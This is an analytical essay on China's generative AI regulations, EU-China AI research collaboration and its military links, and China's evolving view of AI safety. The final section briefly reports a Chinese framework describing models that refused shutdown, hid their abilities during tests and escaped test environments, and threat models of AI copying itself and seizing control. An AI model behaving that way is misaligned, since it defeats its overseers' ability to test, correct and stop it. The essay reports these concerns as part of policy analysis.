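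Some details of the item are less reliable. It says the draft has 23 articles, but the translation has 21. It also says that AI output had to espouse "Xi Jinping thought", but the draft called for "Socialist Core Values" and did not mention Xi. The item calls the draft the world's first attempt to regulate generative AI. Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, already covered almost the same technology, though their drafters had deepfakes in mind.

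### What changed in the final rules

The final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, was considerably milder:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use | Services offered to the public in China |
| Responsibility for output | Provider | Provider |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take steps to improve accuracy |
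| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop it, retrain and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' real names | Required | No separate requirement |

Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, attribute the final version's narrower scope and lighter duties to feedback during the public consultation. They also found that it put more emphasis on developing the industry than the draft did. Some prominent Chinese scholars had argued that the greatest danger for the country was falling behind in AI.

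The Interim Measures were still the core of the system in 2026, but technical standards now supply much of the detail. A standard of February 2024 describes how to test a chatbot before release. The developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. A second bank contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is asked. This second test discourages cautious companies from making their chatbots refuse anything that sounds political. A national standard that followed in 2025 also requires developers to check the sources of their training data and get separate consent for using sensitive personal information, according to the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*.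 Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

### Did the rules hold Chinese AI back?

MERICS predicted in 2023 that the draft would slow China's AI development and push companies towards specialised products rather than open-ended chatbots like ChatGPT. Several of the DigiChina experts expected something similar. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, thought Chinese developers would struggle to assemble large enough datasets under the draft's strict demands.

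*Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a September 2024 MERICS comment by Wendy Chang, attributes China's late start to heavy regulation. The first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. But by the time Chang was writing, 117 had been approved, and many were general-purpose chatbots, which the forecasters had thought unlikely.

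Later events went further against the forecasts, most clearly the success of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) describes a system of "managed pluralism", in which companies compete under conditions the state provides, including cheap power, computing centres in the western provinces and guaranteed demand for Chinese chips. Yu makes a good case that Beijing wanted its AI companies to succeed, but doesn't isolate the effect of the content rules, without which Chinese AI might have advanced faster.

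The forecasters were also judging a draft, and the CAC dropped or softened several of the demands that worried them most. Under the final rules, a laboratory can develop and test a model without meeting the content requirements, which apply once it offers a service to the Chinese public. The censorship also mainly affects subjects that matter little to a model's technical ability. Journalists who tried DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 found that it would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, but it was very good at mathematics and programming.

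## How closely are European and Chinese AI research tied, and what should Europe do?

Researchers in Europe and China wrote nearly 37,000 AI papers together between 2017 and 2022, according to *AI Entanglements*, a November 2023 MERICS report that von Carnap co-wrote. About 44 percent of the papers had a co-author at a Chinese institution with military ties. The report nevertheless advises European governments against breaking off the collaboration.

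### How the authors counted

The papers come from OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications. The count includes English-language papers that match a list of AI keywords and have at least one author at an institution in China or Hong Kong and one in Europe, which here means the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland. Authors count by institution rather than nationality, so a Chinese doctoral student in Munich counts as European. Company labs count by the location of their headquarters, so a paper from Huawei's German lab counts as Chinese and one from Siemens in Beijing counts as German.

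For investment data, the authors used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding. They also profiled individual labs from public sources and contacted about 40 practitioners and experts, eight of whom agreed to anonymous interviews. They left out patents, and paper counts miss much of the research that companies keep private.

### Britain's large share

Of the 36,951 joint papers, 17,266 (47 percent) involved a British institution. Germany came next with 4,472 (12 percent). The country figures add up to 42,069, about 5,100 more than the number of papers, because a paper with authors in London, Munich and Beijing counts for both Britain and Germany.

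Science|Business' *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses* (2023) reported that Britain had more joint papers than the entire EU. The report's introduction also ranks Britain ahead of the EU, using another database, but the report's own figures contradict this. Excluding papers with a British institution leaves 19,685. Norway and Switzerland took part in at most 2,031 of those, so at least 17,654 involved an EU country and no British institution.

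Joint European-Chinese papers grew from about 5 percent of Europe's AI output in 2017 to 10 percent in 2021. Their share of China's English-language output, which was itself growing quickly, rose only from 6 to 8 percent. Joint British-Chinese papers rose from 11 to 21 percent of Britain's output but made up only about 3 percent of China's English-language output. Arcesati and colleagues see this imbalance as a possible sign that Britain depends on Chinese talent.

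This way of counting probably exaggerates the dependence. A paper with nine Chinese authors and one British author counts as a full British paper. Arcesati told Science|Business that the joint papers tended to have many more authors with Chinese affiliations than European ones, so dividing each paper among its authors would give a lower British figure. Many of the authors at European institutions also seem to be Chinese students and researchers working with colleagues in China. Individual scientists start most of the projects, and few of the papers come from formal agreements between universities.

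About half of the papers named a source of funding, and Chinese bodies accounted for 79 percent of the grants and other support listed. Arcesati thought this funding might let China influence research priorities. But the figure is a share of acknowledgements, not of money, so a small Chinese grant counts as much as a large European one.

Europe benefits too. Papers written with Chinese partners are cited more often than European papers in general, although this is weaker evidence of quality because papers by international teams tend to be cited more anyway. Computer vision, which lets software interpret images, is a better example, since China leads the field and European researchers often work on it with Chinese colleagues.

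### Research with military and surveillance uses

Much AI research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or surveillance applications. For example, the same computer vision methods can help find cancer cells or pick out the facial features of an ethnic minority.

The report counts 16,386 joint papers with Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties to. It calls this "roughly half", but the share is 44 percent. The category is also very broad. The report's table of military-linked institutions accounts for just under 14,000 papers, even with some counted more than once, so the total must include papers with other institutions. Those institutions probably come from the longer list in the annex, where Arcesati and colleagues include large general universities such as Peking and Zhejiang.

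Only about 1,800 papers in the table, or 5 percent of the whole dataset, involved institutions directly under the military. Most of those involved the National University of Defense Technology, the military's leading research university. About 10,000 papers, counting duplicates, involved the "Seven Sons of National Defence", nominally civilian universities that supply the armed forces and the arms industry with research and staff.

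A partner's military ties are weak evidence of what a particular paper is about, so the authors also searched for subjects such as target tracking and facial recognition. Some of the results are hard to explain as civilian research. In 2019 a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, published a paper on controlling the time and angle of impact, a standard problem in missile guidance. In 2022 London South Bank University worked with a state shipbuilder and another of the Seven Sons on a study of how drones can track targets.

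Other examples are more ambiguous. A researcher at the German military's university in Munich worked with a Chinese military university on software that finds buildings in aerial and satellite images. According to the report, automated targeting requires extracting data from such images, but mapmakers need to do this too. The annex also lists a 2019 paper by Leiden University and the National University of Defense Technology on transferring fashion styles between pictures of people. The reason given is that image generation could help with disinformation, but that connection seems weak for this paper.

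The report shows that Europeans worked on sensitive subjects with risky partners, and that universities had often failed to prevent it. It gives no total for the papers it classes as problematic, doesn't trace any of them to a weapon or a police system, and doesn't show how much the Chinese military gained.

### Labs and investment

The joint lab LIAMA shows how the relationship has changed. The French computer science institute INRIA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation founded it in 1997, partly to help Chinese researchers publish abroad. At its peak it connected 18 labs. Its last reported activities date from 2019, by which time the Chinese institute was a world leader. The Chinese institute also works with the police, including on facial and iris recognition, so the authors doubt that European officials would approve some of LIAMA's old projects today.

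The Technical University of Berlin's joint lab with Northwestern Polytechnical University looks more one-sided. It works on brain-computer interfaces and control theory, with a strong focus on drones. Almost all of its publications and patents have come out in China, and Northwestern Polytechnical is the Chinese military's main drone supplier.

Siemens opened its first AI lab outside Germany in Beijing in 2019 to be near industrial customers and skilled staff. That same year, Huawei promised to spend €100 million over five years on its AI programme in Europe, and its researchers co-wrote 534 papers with European partners during the period studied. Huawei's labs in Zurich, Paris and London do mostly basic research, but its Dublin lab works on recognising people and their actions in video. European companies have remained cautious about China. MERICS (2025) found that worries about intellectual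 property there were especially pressing in AI, quantum technology and a few other strategic fields.

Investment ties were much thinner than research ties:

| 2017 to 2022 | Chinese investors in European AI companies | European investors in Chinese AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 98 of 8,037 | 81 of 2,165 |
| Share of all deals | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Companies funded | 76 | 64 |
| Total raised in these deals | €1.4 billion | €11.2 billion |

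The sums include money from every investor in a deal, so they don't show how much Chinese or European investors contributed. The Chinese share is also probably underestimated, because some Chinese-controlled funds have their headquarters outside China.

A few deals were worrying despite the small numbers. A British private equity firm helped lead a €12.8 million investment in Marknum, which sells data analysis to police in China, including in Xinjiang. SynSense, a Zurich university spin-off that makes brain-inspired chips, received €200,000 in EU research money and reportedly moved its headquarters to China in 2020.

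### How reliable is the paper count?

The count leaves out most of China's AI research. The report cites a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, which found that about 80 percent of Chinese AI papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals. Few of those had foreign co-authors. The report acknowledges that including such papers would make Europe's share much smaller. If the same proportion held in 2021, joint papers with Europe would fall from 8 percent of China's output to about 2 percent. This makes the relationship look even more lopsided, although a count of papers treats a minor article in a local journal the same as an important discovery.

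A more serious problem is that some of the papers may not be about AI. The most common subject label in the dataset is quantum mechanics, with 10,329 papers, ahead of machine learning with 9,278. Natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, has only 1,444. A paper can have several labels, and some AI researchers work on quantum problems, but it is unlikely that so many do. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex's labels are rough.

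The keyword list is loose too, since it includes "algorithm", "parameter" and "cascade". To exclude accidental matches, the study counted only papers that OpenAlex also labels "Artificial Intelligence". That helps only if this label is more accurate than the one for quantum mechanics. The keyword search and OpenAlex's label produced sets of similar size, but the sets could still contain different papers. A comparison with Scopus, a rival database, was more reassuring, since the two databases' counts of papers by Swedish and Chinese researchers usually differed by less than 5 percent. But this tested OpenAlex's coverage more than its definition of AI.

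The total of 36,951 is therefore best read as a rough estimate of joint research in AI and neighbouring fields. The growth over time and Britain's lead are more reliable findings, as long as the labelling errors were similar across years and countries. The individual military examples don't depend on the total.

### Should Europe restrict the collaboration?

Arcesati and colleagues want Europe to manage the risks of working with China and keep most of the ties. They propose that EU countries:

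- compare European and Chinese strengths in AI before setting priorities for cooperation
- put more money into European labs, start-ups and training
- create a body to advise researchers on Chinese partners
- consider narrow security checks on people working in sensitive fields
- consider export controls on some AI software and trained models
- start gathering data on European investment in sensitive Chinese industries

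Governments should also consider refusing clearance for certain AI subjects to students from universities linked to China's military, police or intelligence services.

The report itself contains much of the evidence for stricter limits. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to turn civilian research to military use, so even a harmless project can train people who later work on weapons. EU export controls exempt basic research and mostly cover hardware. In the report, one university's export control officer says that scientists there routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with military-linked partners in China. Relying on researchers' judgement is unlikely to work well at such a university, whereas a ban on named institutions would at least be easy to understand and enforce.

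The authors argue that a ban would deprive Europe of useful research on new drugs, early signs of cancer and energy-saving phone networks. Europe would also lose contact with a country that leads in parts of AI, and China might become more closed. A ban wouldn't keep European results from China either, since scientists publish most of them.

The point about publication is weaker than the others, since the authors themselves write that important knowledge can pass between people during the research, and a published paper doesn't convey all of it. They do give two cases in which advice was enough. iFlytek, a Chinese company that had built monitoring tools for the police, approached a speech recognition researcher, and a mathematician working on target recognition was about to invite a Chinese specialist in killer drones. Both researchers listened to security advisers and did not go ahead. But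 two cases are little evidence of how often researchers ask for advice or take it.

How much research a ban would disrupt depends mainly on how far it goes. Ending work with institutions directly under the Chinese military would affect about 5 percent of the joint papers, so the authors' warnings about lost science are a weak argument against so narrow a measure. They accept that governments should cut ties where the risks are "prohibitive". Extending the ban to the Seven Sons would affect up to another 27 percent, including medical and environmental research. The real disagreement is over these partnerships, and the report doesn't specify which of them should end.

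EU policy has since moved in the direction the report proposed. In May 2024 the member states adopted a recommendation on research security that asks universities and funders to assess the risks of foreign partnerships, without singling out China. In January 2025 the European Commission asked governments to review their companies' foreign investments in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. Neither measure was binding. Europe's dilemma hasn't changed much. *Fragmented Europe* (Wessling and Bartsch, 2026) describes China as a strong competitor in industry and science that still attracts European scientists as a research partner.

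### Working with China on AI safety

*AI Entanglements* discusses AI safety in one short passage of its introduction. The authors wrote that experts seemed more worried than policymakers about the side effects of technological rivalry. They noted concerns that increasingly capable systems such as GPT-4 could pose serious social and even existential risks unless safety research kept pace. They said countries would have to work together on this, and were encouraged that China had taken part in the British government's AI safety summit earlier that month.

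The report's conclusion lists safe development among the things Europe would sacrifice by cutting China off. But the report gives little evidence that European and Chinese researchers were doing much safety work together. Its keyword list includes "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the report gives no figure for joint papers on the subject. Its most concrete example is a line about Siemens researching ethical, safe and responsible AI with Chinese partners.

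Chinese officials now openly discuss the danger of losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the CAC. According to the framework, future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version in 2025 added a principle of preventing loss of control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

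TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development as models learn to improve themselves, and that progress could outrun people's ability to predict and control it. The framework also describes models that reportedly refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of test environments into real systems. It calls for work towards shared international principles on catastrophic AI risks.

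Judging by these documents, the gap between experts and policymakers in China has narrowed, at least in what officials say. Officials are still much less alarmed than the American companies. The same framework makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and it counts other countries' export controls among the safety risks because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. When the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to improve many industries. In his view, many Americans treat each new advance as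 a sign that human-level AI is close, but China's leaders don't.

China also wants international cooperation, preferably through the United Nations. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing is inviting more countries to join its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The most practical step so far is an agreement with Washington, made during Xi's visit in September 2026, to hold talks on AI risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, notes that the Chinese statement on the summit gave few details. Asked whether the talks marked a change of policy, the foreign ministry repeated that the UN should be the main forum, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance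 with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

These developments support the report's view that China would take part in international work on AI safety. They give less support to its argument that Europe must preserve research ties for the sake of safety, because the new incident channel is between China and the United States. European research could still matter indirectly. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese labs expect to build on the alignment and security work of their American competitors. If so, they could also use safety research that Europeans publish, with or without a Chinese co-author.
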